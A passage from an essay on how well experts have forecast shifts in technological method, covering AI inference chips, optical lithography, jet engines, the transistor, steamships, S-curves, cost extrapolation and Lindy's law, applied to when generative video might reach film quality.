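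If companies used the whole 207-fold gain for training, Hoffmann's scaling formula implies that they could remove about 60% of a model's avoidable error with the same amount of electricity. But electricity is a small part of the cost for now. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000.

### A limit that kept moving

The chip industry has misjudged a limit of this kind before. Manufacturers print circuits using optical lithography, which shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer, a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. Since 1977, experts have repeatedly said this method was about to reach its limit. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry to find out why these predictions kept being wrong.

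The forecasts rested on a standard formula from optics:

narrowest line = k × wavelength / aperture

The aperture is a measure of the lens's size, and k depends on the coating and the rest of the process. Experts in 1977 took k to be 1, the largest practical aperture to be 0.167 and the shortest usable wavelength to be 0.24 micrometres. That gave a limit of 1.44 micrometres, and they expected X-rays or electron beams to take over within a few years.

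The limit on the aperture came partly from what customers wanted. A larger lens prints finer lines but leaves less margin for error in the distance to the wafer. This margin, the depth of focus, is about 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². Chipmakers wanted it to be three times the line width, which requires an aperture of 0.167 or less when k is 1. Once they learned to position wafers more precisely, a margin of one line width was enough, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon found ways to make the larger lenses, and better coatings reduced k.

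| | Assumed in 1977 | Factories, early 1990s | Laboratories, early 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aperture | 0.167 | up to 0.5 | up to 0.5 |
| k | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Narrowest line at a wavelength of 0.24 micrometres | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The bottom row shows what the formula allows with the best lenses, which not every factory achieved. By 1994 experts had moved their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected optical lithography to lose its leading role within three to four years. They were also wrong about this. According to SemiWiki, manufacturers took the technique as far as the 14-nanometre generation of chips, partly by printing a single layer in several exposures. The name "14-nanometre" overstates how small the features are.

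Meanwhile, the technologies expected to replace optical lithography struggled. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which needed a particle accelerator as its source and masks as small as the circuit itself. Electron beams drew extremely fine lines, but only one point at a time. Chip History's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history* reports that supporters hoped for 30 wafers an hour but got three on a good day. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines for lines of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 such a machine had to reach 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. The engineer Fabian Pease concluded that a new technology has to be ten times better to displace an established one. The early steam turbine is a counterexample, since it won customers while it was still less fuel-efficient, but it had other advantages that electron beams lacked.

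The eventual successor was extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which entered volume production only around 2019. It uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the most advanced machines before it. One exposure can replace three or four on a 7-nanometre chip, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*. The Dutch company ASML has an effective monopoly on the machines, but according to TechInsights' *Are there no more wavelengths?*, it was not an early supporter of the technology and joined reluctantly.

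The formula was correct throughout, but the forecasts failed because people put the current state of lenses, coatings and factories into it and treated the result as a law of physics. Ho's estimate is more careful because it uses wide ranges, but it could fail in the same way. Optical lithography also gives a reason to be cautious about the steam analogy. People who expected a replacement technology, the equivalent of the turbine, in 1977 would have waited about forty years while the old method kept improving.

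### What companies have built

Most new AI chips try to shorten the path data takes between memory and arithmetic units. When a model generates text, a watt spent on faster memory produces more tokens than a watt spent on arithmetic (*Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, 2026).

**Wafer-sized chips.** A factory normally cuts each wafer into many chips. Cerebras keeps nearly the whole wafer as one chip, with 44 gigabytes of very fast memory spread among the arithmetic units. A large model occupies several wafers. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 750 tokens a second on this hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed. In Cerebras's own measurements, reported in Er's *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (2026), the model finished a set of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast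 with no loss of quality. This gain is smaller than 14 times, presumably because the tasks include steps that the chip does not speed up, such as running other software.

Quality did not improve either. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times faster* describes the service as a new way to run an existing model. GPT-5.6 Sol would have run faster on a Cerebras wafer, but it would still have missed the short storyboard for *The House on the Borderland*.

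Hardware may have influenced the model's design, however. The commentator mtslive, in *The Sol Also Rises*, suspects that OpenAI built it to fit the limited memory of Cerebras chips, and that this may have made it less capable. The evidence is mostly timing, since OpenAI signed a large contract with Cerebras in January 2026 and reportedly finished the basic training in March. Two months is very little time to redesign a leading model, so the theory is plausible only if OpenAI was planning for the chips before it signed. The memory limit is real, as Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains. A wafer has no spare area for more memory, so Cerebras plans to stack memory on top of it, two product generations from now.

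**Chips for a single model.** The Canadian company Taalas builds a model's parameters into a chip's wiring, so the chip never has to fetch them. Its first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 2,000 for Cerebras's chips and 600 for Groq's on the same model. kaitchup, who worked for Taalas as a contractor, writes that HC1 "clearly impacts model quality". To save space, Taalas stored most parameters with only 3 or 6 bits, and it acknowledges that this lowers quality. It plans to use 4-bit numbers in a standard format next.

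Each new model needs a new chip, which takes about two months because Taalas has to change only two metal layers. At HC1's density, a trillion-parameter model would fill 125 chips. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* reports that the company planned a denser version for leading models by winter 2026. In November AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, finished buying Taalas for up to $2.9 billion, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). AMD intends to use the technology alongside its GPUs but has not said when.

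Etched (2026) makes less restrictive chips for running models. They work with several transformers and with Mamba, a newer design that, like recurrent networks, carries forward a fixed-size summary. The company delivered its first rack in July to the trading firm Jane Street, which called the early results pleasing. Etched claims the best speed in its class but gave no figures with either announcement.

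**Calculation inside the memory.** An analogue chip can store a parameter as the electrical conductance of a tiny component. When the chip applies a voltage, the current through the component equals voltage times conductance, which performs the multiplication without moving the parameter. Currents that meet on one wire add up. But analogue currents are noisy, and converting them to digital numbers and back takes energy. Samsung and others have instead put small digital processors inside memory chips, which gives five to ten times the memory speed per watt. Ma and Patterson still doubt that this will suit large language models, because software has to divide the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate. Olmo 3 would have to be divided into at least a thousand such pieces.

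Optical chips calculate with light, and most brain-inspired chips send short pulses only when there is a signal to pass on. Neither kind yet runs a leading generative model as a commercial service. Extropic's more unusual design uses the random flickering of very low-power transistors for part of the calculation. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) claims more than a hundredfold saving in energy over GPUs. But the figure applies to transformer-like models that the company designed for its chip, and the chip would share the work with conventional processors, so the result gives no reason to expect the same saving on GPT-5.6 Sol.

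| Chip | Status in late 2026 | Reported result | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras wafer | Limited service for customers | Up to 14 times as fast; whole tasks 5.6 times | None found |
| Taalas HC1 | Public demonstration | About 8 times as fast as Cerebras on a small model | Somewhat worse |
| Etched | First rack delivered | No figures with its announcements | Unknown |
| Extropic Z1 | Research | Over 100 times less energy, on special models | Not comparable |

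All the figures come from the companies or people who worked with them.

### What would cheaper computing buy?

A faster chip doesn't make a given model more capable, but cheaper computing can still improve the results, because a company can spend the savings on a larger model, longer reasoning or more attempts. More attempts help most in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

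Cheaper chips would benefit films less, because generating enough clips is already affordable and they would not help anyone choose which ones match. They would help more with training, for example by making it affordable to reward a video model for correct physics over millions of attempts.

Hardware could also change the method by making a neglected idea practical, as GPUs did for deep networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips designed for transformers will hold back text diffusion, which lacks efficient hardware. On GPUs, the risk seems smaller than the paper suggests, because text diffusion works on many tokens at once and can use arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. The risk would grow if companies replaced GPUs with chips built to write one token at a time. Those chips would also do little for video models, which need arithmetic more than fast memory.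 AMD's plan to combine GPUs with such chips makes this replacement less likely.

Extropic expects its hardware to lead eventually to a new kind of model. If that happened, the chip would be the equivalent of the turbine. So far, its main achievement is an imitation of the transformer. The chips that already run commercial models lower the cost of the present method, but they don't provide a reliable way to judge scenes and plots, which film-making systems lack.

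## How well have earlier method shifts been foreseen?

Bramwell expected the steam engine of his day to disappear. In power stations it did, but he named the wrong successor. The engineers who expected optical lithography to be replaced also named the wrong successor, and their dates were off by decades. Two cases are too few to judge how well experts foresee such shifts. Jet engines, the transistor and ocean steamships add three more, but the sample should also include technologies that experts expected to take over and that never did.

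### Why propellers were going to fail

The historian Edward Constant introduced the term "presumptive anomaly" in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). It means a scientific reason to expect that a working technology will fail under future conditions, or that a very different one will do much better. The anomaly is presumptive because nothing has gone wrong yet. Constant's main example is the aircraft propeller.

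The tip of a propeller blade moves forward with the aircraft while it also goes round, so its speed through the air is

tip speed = √(V² + (π × D × n)²)

where V is the speed of the aircraft, D the diameter of the propeller and n the number of turns per second. Take a propeller 3.3 metres across that makes 1,400 turns a minute. At 250 miles an hour its tips move at about 267 metres per second, and at 500 miles an hour at about 329. Sound travels at about 303 metres per second at 30,000 feet, so the faster aircraft's propeller tips would be supersonic. They would then create shock waves, which waste power. A slower propeller postpones the problem, but the tips always move faster than the aircraft itself.

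A jet engine has no propeller. It draws in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas rush out at the back. On the way out, the gas turns a turbine that drives the compressor. Engineers had looked at jet propulsion well before the 1930s and mostly rejected it, for a sound reason. An engine gets thrust by pushing air backwards, and it wastes less energy if it pushes a lot of air gently than if it pushes a little air hard. The share of the energy that moves the aircraft is

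2 / (1 + jet speed / flight speed)

with both speeds measured relative to the aircraft. Suppose the jet leaves at 1,200 miles an hour. At a flight speed of 250 miles an hour the share is 34%, whereas a propeller that pushes air back at 300 would get 91%. At 500 miles an hour the jet's share rises to 59%, just as the propeller runs into trouble.

Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards did a calculation of this kind in 1923 for 250 miles an hour, the highest flying speed then expected. He concluded that a jet would burn several times as much fuel as a propeller engine. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter on the American research laboratory at Langley, puts the figure at four times, and a history published by NASA (2023) at five. Buckingham saw "no prospect whatsoever" that jet propulsion would ever be of practical value. His arithmetic was sound, but it did not justify "ever",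 because the result depended on a flying speed that was about to double. Langley's engineers accepted his conclusion for more than fifteen years and did not repeat the analysis for 500 miles an hour until 1939.

### Did the inventors see it coming?

Frank Whittle, a British air force pilot, began thinking about gas turbines for aircraft around 1928 and had a patent in 1930. Hans von Ohain independently reached a similar design in Germany.

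Historians disagree about whether the limits of propellers at high speed led Whittle and von Ohain to work on jet engines. Constant says they did, and Meher-Homji supports him in *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery*, writing that both men clearly saw that fast aircraft would need something other than propellers. The NASA history rejects Constant's account and finds little evidence that either man was thinking about the speed of sound. It argues that they wanted a simpler engine suited to flight. By then, piston engines had superchargers for thin air, extra cylinders for power, and coolers to remove the heat from both. Von Ohain started from the idea that an engine with a continuous flame should be lighter and smoother than one with pistons.

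Whittle (1945) recalled in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* that the main argument against the gas turbine was that the compressor would use up nearly all the power the turbine produced. Suppose that, without losses, the turbine would produce 100 units of work and the compressor would need 50. If each machine is 65% efficient, the turbine delivers 65 units and the compressor needs 77, so the engine cannot keep itself running. At 80%, the turbine delivers 80 and the compressor needs 62.5, which leaves 17.5 for thrust. Moderate improvements in two components therefore turn an engine that cannot run into one that can. In 1938, the German firm Junkers had an engine that was still too inefficient. It worked on the test stand but, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*, would not run under its own power.

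Unlike other engineers, Whittle did not take the low efficiencies of existing turbines and compressors as fixed. He also saw that flight would help, because cold air at high altitude makes the engine more efficient and the aircraft's speed does part of the compressing.

The scientific warning was publicly available. In 1935 the world's leading aerodynamicists met in Rome and seriously discussed flight at the speed of sound and beyond. The makers of piston engines ignored the meeting, although, as von Ohain said much later, "it should have scared the hell out of them". Roy Fedden, a leading British engine designer, had predicted in the title of a 1933 article that the next decade's aircraft engines would be advanced but not radical. NASA's historian calls this prediction wrong, but it was nearly right about the engines in use, since almost every aircraft still had pistons in 1943. Fedden did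 not foresee the jet engine that was about to replace them, and he expected any radical successor to appear in cars first.

### What the 1940 committee actually concluded

A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences often appears in collections of foolish predictions because it dismissed the jet engine after one had flown. The dates are right, since the committee reported in 1940 and the first jet aircraft, the German Heinkel 178, flew on 27 August 1939. Whittle's engine had run on a test bench in 1937 and first flew in May 1941.

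The committee's wording was milder than the legend. According to SoftInWay's *Gas Turbine Technology in Aircraft Propulsion* (2015), the committee wrote that the gas turbine "in its present state" could hardly be considered feasible for aeroplanes, mainly because of its weight. That qualification matters, as does Bramwell's "in all probability".

*The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion*, by two American naval officers (Simpson and Sawyer, 1950), describes what is apparently the same committee. The navy had asked it about engines for ships, and aeroplanes were not its main business. After almost two years of study, it recommended that the navy start building gas turbines. The members could not have known about the German flight, which was so secret that the Langley laboratory heard of it only in 1944.

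They wrongly assumed that all gas turbines would be as heavy as the industrial machines they knew. Ten years later, Simpson and Sawyer used two pounds per horsepower as a cautious figure for light gas turbines adapted from aircraft, compared with 16 pounds for a destroyer's steam machinery.

The best forecast of when jets would replace piston engines came from people who had already seen a working jet engine. When General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army's air force, visited England in April 1941, advocates of the jet told him that fighters would have no piston engines in ten years and that other aircraft would lose them within another five. Arnold was enthusiastic but not "super-enthusiastic", because in thirty years he had heard too many promises of this kind. The forecast was about right for new fighters but too early for other aircraft. Spinardi and Slayton (2015) note in *Greener Aviation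 Take-off (Delayed)* that the Boeing 707 entered service only in 1958. Small private aircraft still use piston engines. In *The Westinghouse Aviation Gas Turbine Division 1950-1960*, Lagasse (1997) dates the jet's rise to dominance to the fifteen years after the war.

Even after jets had flown, experts favored a design that was later abandoned. Eastman Jacobs, one of Langley's best aerodynamicists, was developing a hybrid in which an ordinary piston engine drove a compressor inside a duct, with fuel burning behind it. In July 1941 Vannevar Bush, who chaired the government's aeronautics committee, knew that Whittle's engine was much further along, but thought Jacobs's would prove "equally or more interesting" in the long run. The military dropped Jacobs's hybrid, which was heavy, complicated and weak for its size, in 1943.

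American experts were also right too early about compressors. The steam-turbine manufacturers whom Bush recruited all chose compressors in which the air flows along the shaft. Nearly all large jet engines eventually used this type, but the blades in early versions kept breaking, and Whittle's cruder compressor, which pushes the air outwards, was ready years sooner. An engineer who correctly predicted in 1941 which type would prevail, and chose it for that reason, would still have made the worse decision for the war.

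### The search for the transistor

Managers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, saw the need for a new device long before anyone could build one. Telephone exchanges connected calls with relays, which are switches with moving metal contacts, and amplified the calls with vacuum tubes, in which a small voltage controls the flow of electrons from a hot wire. Relays were slow and wore out, while tubes used a lot of power and burned out.

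Mervin Kelly, who became director of research in 1936, knew the tubes' faults well because he had run the department that made them. *Crystal Fire* (1997), by Michael Riordan and Lillian Hoddeson, describes how Kelly urged the young physicist William Shockley to look for an electronic replacement for the relays. After the war, Kelly set up a group to study semiconductors, materials such as silicon and germanium that conduct electricity better than glass but worse than metal.

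Shockley planned a device in which a voltage applied from outside a thin piece of semiconductor would draw electrons to its surface and make it conduct better, so that a weak signal could control a strong current. He calculated that this should work easily, but the group's experiments found almost no effect. John Bardeen suggested in 1946 that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior. While investigating those electrons in December 1947, Bardeen and Walter Brattain pressed two gold contacts onto a piece of germanium and found that the device amplified a signal. Their transistor worked on a different principle from the one the group had set out to use.

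The economist Richard Nelson drew a lesson for research managers from these events in *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962). Kelly could choose a promising field and good people, but nobody could have specified the right device in advance and ordered the group to make it, let alone set a date. AT&T opened its first large electronic exchange in 1965, almost thirty years after Kelly took over research.

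Shockley's original idea was also sound. Researchers at Bell Laboratories made a practical version around 1960, after learning to control the surface of silicon, and nearly every modern chip uses later versions of it. Neither the 1945 failure nor the Junkers engine's failure to run was evidence against the principle behind the device.

### Sail, steam and the "sailing ship effect"

In the early nineteenth century, shipowners believed that no vessel could carry enough fuel to steam across an ocean. The *Savannah*'s Atlantic crossing in 1819 gave them some evidence. The Geophysical Institute's *Propulsion and Paradigms* recounts that she took just under four weeks but ran her engine for only 85 hours, because she could not hold enough coal to run it longer.

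Building larger ships removed the limit. At a given speed, the power a ship needs grows roughly with the area of hull in the water, while the room for coal grows with its volume. Doubling a ship's dimensions therefore gives it eight times the room but only about quadruples the fuel it needs. The *Great Western* crossed the Atlantic in 15 days in 1838 and made a profit with seven passengers. Piston engines on land had become harder to build as they grew, but at sea a larger hull made the steam engine practical for ocean crossings. The shipowners were right about the steamers they knew, but a larger ship of the same design proved them wrong.

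Sail survived for decades after that. Knick Harley showed in *The Shift from Sailing Ships to Steamships, 1850–1890* (1971) that steam took over one route at a time, starting with the short ones, as engines burned less coal. British steam tonnage overtook sail only in the early 1880s.

Sailing ships also became faster and cheaper to run during those decades, and many writers have concluded that the threat from steam caused these improvements. W. H. Ward named this the "sailing ship effect" in 1967, building on S. C. Gilfillan's *Inventing the Ship* (1935). If the effect is common, a late burst of progress in an old method could be a sign that it is about to be replaced.

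Two later studies give reasons to doubt the original example. John Howells reviewed the standard cases in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition* (2002) and found little evidence that the new technology had caused the improvements. Sailing ships competed with other sailing ships, and their builders would have wanted iron hulls and smaller crews anyway. Sandro Mendonça, in *The "Sailing Ship Effect"* (2013), found that much of the progress in sailing ships came before steamers were a serious threat. To show the effect, a historian has to know how quickly the old technology would have improved without a rival, which nobody can observe.

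Borrowing from a rival method is easier to demonstrate than a response to its threat. Late sailing ships used steam winches to handle their sails, and the GANs of 2025 used transformers and other parts of the methods that had displaced them. An old method may therefore improve late because it adopts something useful from its rival, whether or not anyone feels threatened. So a new burst of progress in AI may or may not mean that a replacement is coming.

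### Successors that never took over

Histories of technology mostly describe winners, so Spinardi and Slayton studied aircraft designs that did not take over. In the 1950s the British manufacturer Handley Page proposed an all-wing airliner, with passengers inside the wing and a system to keep air flowing smoothly over its surface. The company claimed it would halve operating costs. Nearly fifty years later, an authoritative study of greener aviation identified the same two ideas as the most promising in aerodynamics, but airliners still have a tube for passengers and separate wings.

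Advanced propeller engines have done no better, even though they could nearly match the speed of ordinary jet engines on much less fuel. They also complicate the story of the presumptive anomaly. New blade designs raised the speed at which propellers become inefficient, so the warning of the 1930s was right about the propellers of the time but not about all propellers.

Spinardi and Slayton attribute the delays to risk. Boeing's 787 cost about $16 billion to develop, a fault can kill hundreds of people, and both manufacturers and regulators judge a new design by experience with old ones. AI companies can test a new kind of video model much more cheaply, so risk should delay them less, though it rises with the cost of a full-size training run.

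The shift to supersonic airliners was predicted more confidently. In the 1960s Boeing expected them to take over long-distance travel, and designed the 747 so that it could be used as a freighter once passengers had moved on. Concorde entered service in 1976, but airlines operated only 14 of them. The last retired in 2003, and the 747 had carried passengers throughout that period.

IBM worked for more than a decade on computers with superconducting switches, which are extremely fast but need intense cold. It ended the project in 1983, when ordinary silicon chips had improved so much that the speed advantage no longer seemed worth the trouble. Simpson and Sawyer were wary of "rosy predictions" for the gas turbine, yet they wrote in 1950 that it would be hard to overstate their confidence that every naval gas turbine would use liquid cooling within ten years. But designers went on to cool the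 blades with air.

### Which forecast has the best record?

The table scores seven forecasts on the three separate points.

| Forecast | Would the old method give way? | What would replace it? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean ships will always need sails (before 1838) | Wrong | No successor expected | Wrong |
| Gas engines will replace steam within fifty years (Bramwell, 1881) | Right in power stations, wrong on the railways | Mostly wrong | Too late for power stations, too early for railways |
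| Electronic devices will replace relays and tubes (Kelly, 1930s) | Right | Right in general, no device named | No date |
| Jets will replace piston aircraft engines (British advocates, 1941) | Right, except in small aircraft | Right | About right for fighters, too early for the rest |
| All-wing airliners will halve costs (Handley Page, 1950s) | Wrong so far | Wrong so far | No date |
| Supersonic airliners will take over long routes (1960s) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
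| X-rays or electron beams will soon replace optical lithography (1977) | Wrong for about forty years | Wrong | Wrong |

Forecasters did best at predicting that an old method would give way, but even then they were wholly or mostly right in only three of the seven cases. They picked the right successor once, or twice if Kelly's general idea counts, and none got the dates right throughout. The proportions mean little because these are famous cases, not a random sample. Still, it is plausible that the successor is harder to predict than the old method's failure, and the date harder still, because each requires more knowledge.

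Kelly and the jet's advocates, who foresaw the shifts correctly, could each point to a particular demand that the old method would meet badly, such as more telephone connections or flight at 500 miles an hour. The lithography forecasters also had a specific reason, but they mistook a limit set by their customers' habits for a physical one. For generative video, the equivalent demand may be keeping hundreds of shots consistent. Nobody has yet shown that today's methods must fail at this, and Google's use of written notes and reference pictures has already reduced the problem.

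The one good set of predicted dates also came late, in April 1941, when Whittle's engine had already been running on the bench for four years. People who wait for comparable evidence about AI's next method will be able to forecast it better, but with much less warning.

### Do technologies follow S-curves?

A less anecdotal approach is to collect performance figures for many technologies and test whether anyone could have predicted them. Managers often assume that a technology follows an S-curve, with slow progress at first, then fast progress, then a plateau:

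performance = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k × (t − midpoint)))

Here t is time and k sets the steepness. If the curve were reliable, people could predict a plateau and prepare for the next method.

Early data on an S-curve contain almost no information about its ceiling. The curve starts out as nearly pure exponential growth and falls below it by a percentage equal to the percentage of the ceiling reached. At 5% of the ceiling, the gap is 5%, which ordinary measurement scatter would hide.

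In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested whether technologies follow a single S-curve. They traced 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. Most did not. Performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump, and it often jumped again after a plateau that looked final, so a company that abandoned a technology at its first plateau would often have left too soon. The curves of rival technologies crossed several times in some cases and never in others.

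Part of this pattern may come from how progress is measured. Companies release products one at a time, so a record of the best product on sale rises in steps even if laboratories progress smoothly. But buyers and forecasters usually see only the products. OpenAI's published error figures show the same pattern, staying nearly flat for almost three years after GPT-4 and then falling steeply. On Sood and Tellis's evidence, such a pause is a poor reason to predict either the end of a method or its replacement.

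### Extrapolating costs

Costs are more predictable. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and electronics. They pretended to stand at various points in the past, forecast the later costs with six different formulas and compared the results with what happened. The best was Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936:

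cost = a × (total number produced so far)^(−w)

If w is 0.32, for example, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 20%. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage a year, did almost as well, because production usually grows exponentially, and then the two formulas give the same curve.

Farmer and François Lafond worked out how far to trust such forecasts in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus random shocks that never wear off. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error after τ years is

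K × √(τ + τ² / m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock and m is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true trend. Suppose costs have fallen 10% a year for 20 years with typical shocks of 15%. In ten years the cost should be about 35% of today's, and there is roughly a two-in-three chance that it will lie between 20% and 62%. When Farmer and Lafond tested a refined version on past data, the real errors were spread about as widely as it predicted.

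These forecasts are much better than any in the table above, but forecasting was easier here because the technologies already exist and have a cost per unit. Farmer and Lafond also left out technologies that showed no clear improvement, so the method works for things that people already know are getting cheaper. It can be applied to the price of a second of generated video, but not to the date of the first full-quality film, because the film has no price until someone can make it.

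### How often does progress jump?

A new method might break a trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such breaks in several dozen historical trends, some thousands of years long. In its *Discontinuous Progress Investigation*, it measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten events that clearly produced jumps of more than a century, and 53 with smaller or less certain jumps.

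Some of the ten came from a new principle. The first nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive, and the telegraph cable of 1858 carried messages across the Atlantic in minutes or hours instead of days. Others came from building something enormous with familiar methods. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship also launched in 1858, was far larger than any ship before it. A sudden jump is therefore not a reliable sign of a new method.

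A new method also doesn't reliably cause a jump. In the record for aircraft speed, AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years' progress. A jet made it in 1956, long after jets had taken the record from propeller planes. Large jumps are also probably rarer across all trends than in AI Impacts' sample, because the researchers chose some trends that they suspected contained one.

### Envelope curves

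If method shifts often don't visibly change the overall trend, a forecaster might do better to ignore the methods and follow the trend. This can be done with an envelope curve, which joins the best performance at each date by any method. Robert Ayres promoted such curves in the 1960s. A standard example is the energy of particle accelerators. Each type of machine levelled off, but physicists kept moving to new types, and the highest energy achieved rose about tenfold every six to eight years for several decades.

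Forecasters use an envelope curve to predict progress without predicting its cause. The main objection is that people draw the curve after they know which methods won and which measure gave a smooth line. That gives them a lot of freedom in how they draw it. For example, Time reported in the 1930s that the aircraft speed record had risen from 30 miles an hour in 1903 to 440 in 1936. A forecaster could have extended those figures by the same number of miles an hour each year, or by the same percentage.

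| Year | Constant gain per year | Constant percentage per year | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 552 mph | 915 mph | 606 mph |
| 1976 | 937 mph | about 11,400 mph | 2,193 mph |

The two forecasts for 1976 differ by a factor of twelve, and neither is close to the actual figure. In the same Time article, the research director of the national aeronautics committee said that progress had to stop at 575 miles an hour "with present wing design". A jet with unswept wings passed that speed in 1945.

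Envelopes can also end without a new method to extend them. The 1976 speed record stood for decades, and airliners have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s because going faster costs more than most passengers will pay. A new method had replaced an old one almost on trend, but the trend then stopped for reasons that had little to do with engines.

OpenAI's falling error figures also form an envelope, because they come from models the company trained in different ways. Someone could extend the line without knowing which change in training will continue it. But we can't predict from the error alone which abilities a model will have, so even a correct extrapolation would not give a date for a film.

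## Why is the date of a breakthrough hard to forecast?

Some philosophers argue that nobody can predict a breakthrough, however good the data. If they are right, bad luck alone does not explain the poor record of past forecasts. But their argument applies much more to what the breakthrough will be than to when it will come.

### Can anyone predict an invention?

Karl Popper gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that we can know where history is going. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets it out in three steps: the growth of knowledge strongly influences history; nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods; so nobody can predict the course of history. The argument depends on the second step. In Popper's words, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because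 if we could, we would know it today. Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof. In 1982 he published a fuller one, intended to show that no scientist or machine can predict its own future results.

According to The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre similarly argued that anyone who predicted the wheel before it existed would have had to describe it, and so would have invented it.

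A person can still predict that something will be invented without knowing what it is. Mervin Kelly at Bell Laboratories expected an electronic replacement for relays but could not have described the transistor. Ballor, in *Tempering predictions of progress*, accepts MacIntyre's argument but adds that radical innovations remain statistically likely. Popper also allowed for predictions of what will happen under given conditions. So the argument rules out describing a truly new idea in advance, but not estimating how often new ideas arrive.

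Popper's argument that we can't predict future knowledge applies to fewer breakthroughs than it seems to. Inventors had described steam turbines centuries before Parsons built a useful one. Researchers knew about backpropagation for decades before they widely accepted deep networks, and diffusion models were published five years before they made very good pictures. In each case people knew the idea but didn't know whether it would work well enough. The method that replaces today's video models may already be in a published paper, among hundreds of ideas that will fail. Popper's argument doesn't rule out identifying it now, but the tests needed to do so are expensive.

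### Inventions that several people make at once

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas list 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. Parsons and de Laval are a similar pair. These cases are evidence that inventions don't depend on rare flashes of genius. If they did, their dates would be close to random. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes more or less inevitable once its parts exist in the surrounding culture. If they were right, a forecaster could watch for those parts.

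The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 such cases with Elinor Barber. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed that chance alone could produce much the same pattern. Price imagined a thousand ripe apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The share of apples that exactly k people reach for is

e^(−1) / k!

| People who make the same discovery | Merton's cases | Price's apples |
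|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | fewer than 1 |

The thousand is arbitrary, so only the proportions count as evidence. They match well except at the bottom of the table. In this model the apples are ripe, as Ogburn and Thomas thought, but 368 of them stay on the tree because nobody happens to reach for them. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that inventions need preconditions, but it doesn't show much about how soon they follow once those preconditions are met. Merton's dates also vary widely, with about a fifth of the cases falling within a single year and about a third spanning ten years or more.

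In September and October 2022, three generative AI teams independently published nearly the same method for training image generators, which Wan later used for video. Diffusion had overtaken GANs the year before, so many researchers were looking for simpler versions of it, and an observer could have expected one soon. Diffusion itself would have been much harder to predict in 2015, though its preconditions are easier to list in hindsight.

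### A probability for the next three years

Scott Alexander tries to estimate the wait without knowing what the new method will be. In the essay on new paradigms at Astral Codex Ten, he lists the landmarks on the way to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a method is a years old, the chance that a comparable advance comes within t years is

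t / (t + a)

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote in 2026, which implies an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so the chance of an advance that large reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander concludes that people who think AI needs a new method still have no reason to assume that method is far away.

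Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates the intuition with a geyser. If the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, according to a sign beside it, an eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems likely. With no other knowledge of geysers, the time since the last eruption is a reasonable guess for the time until the next.

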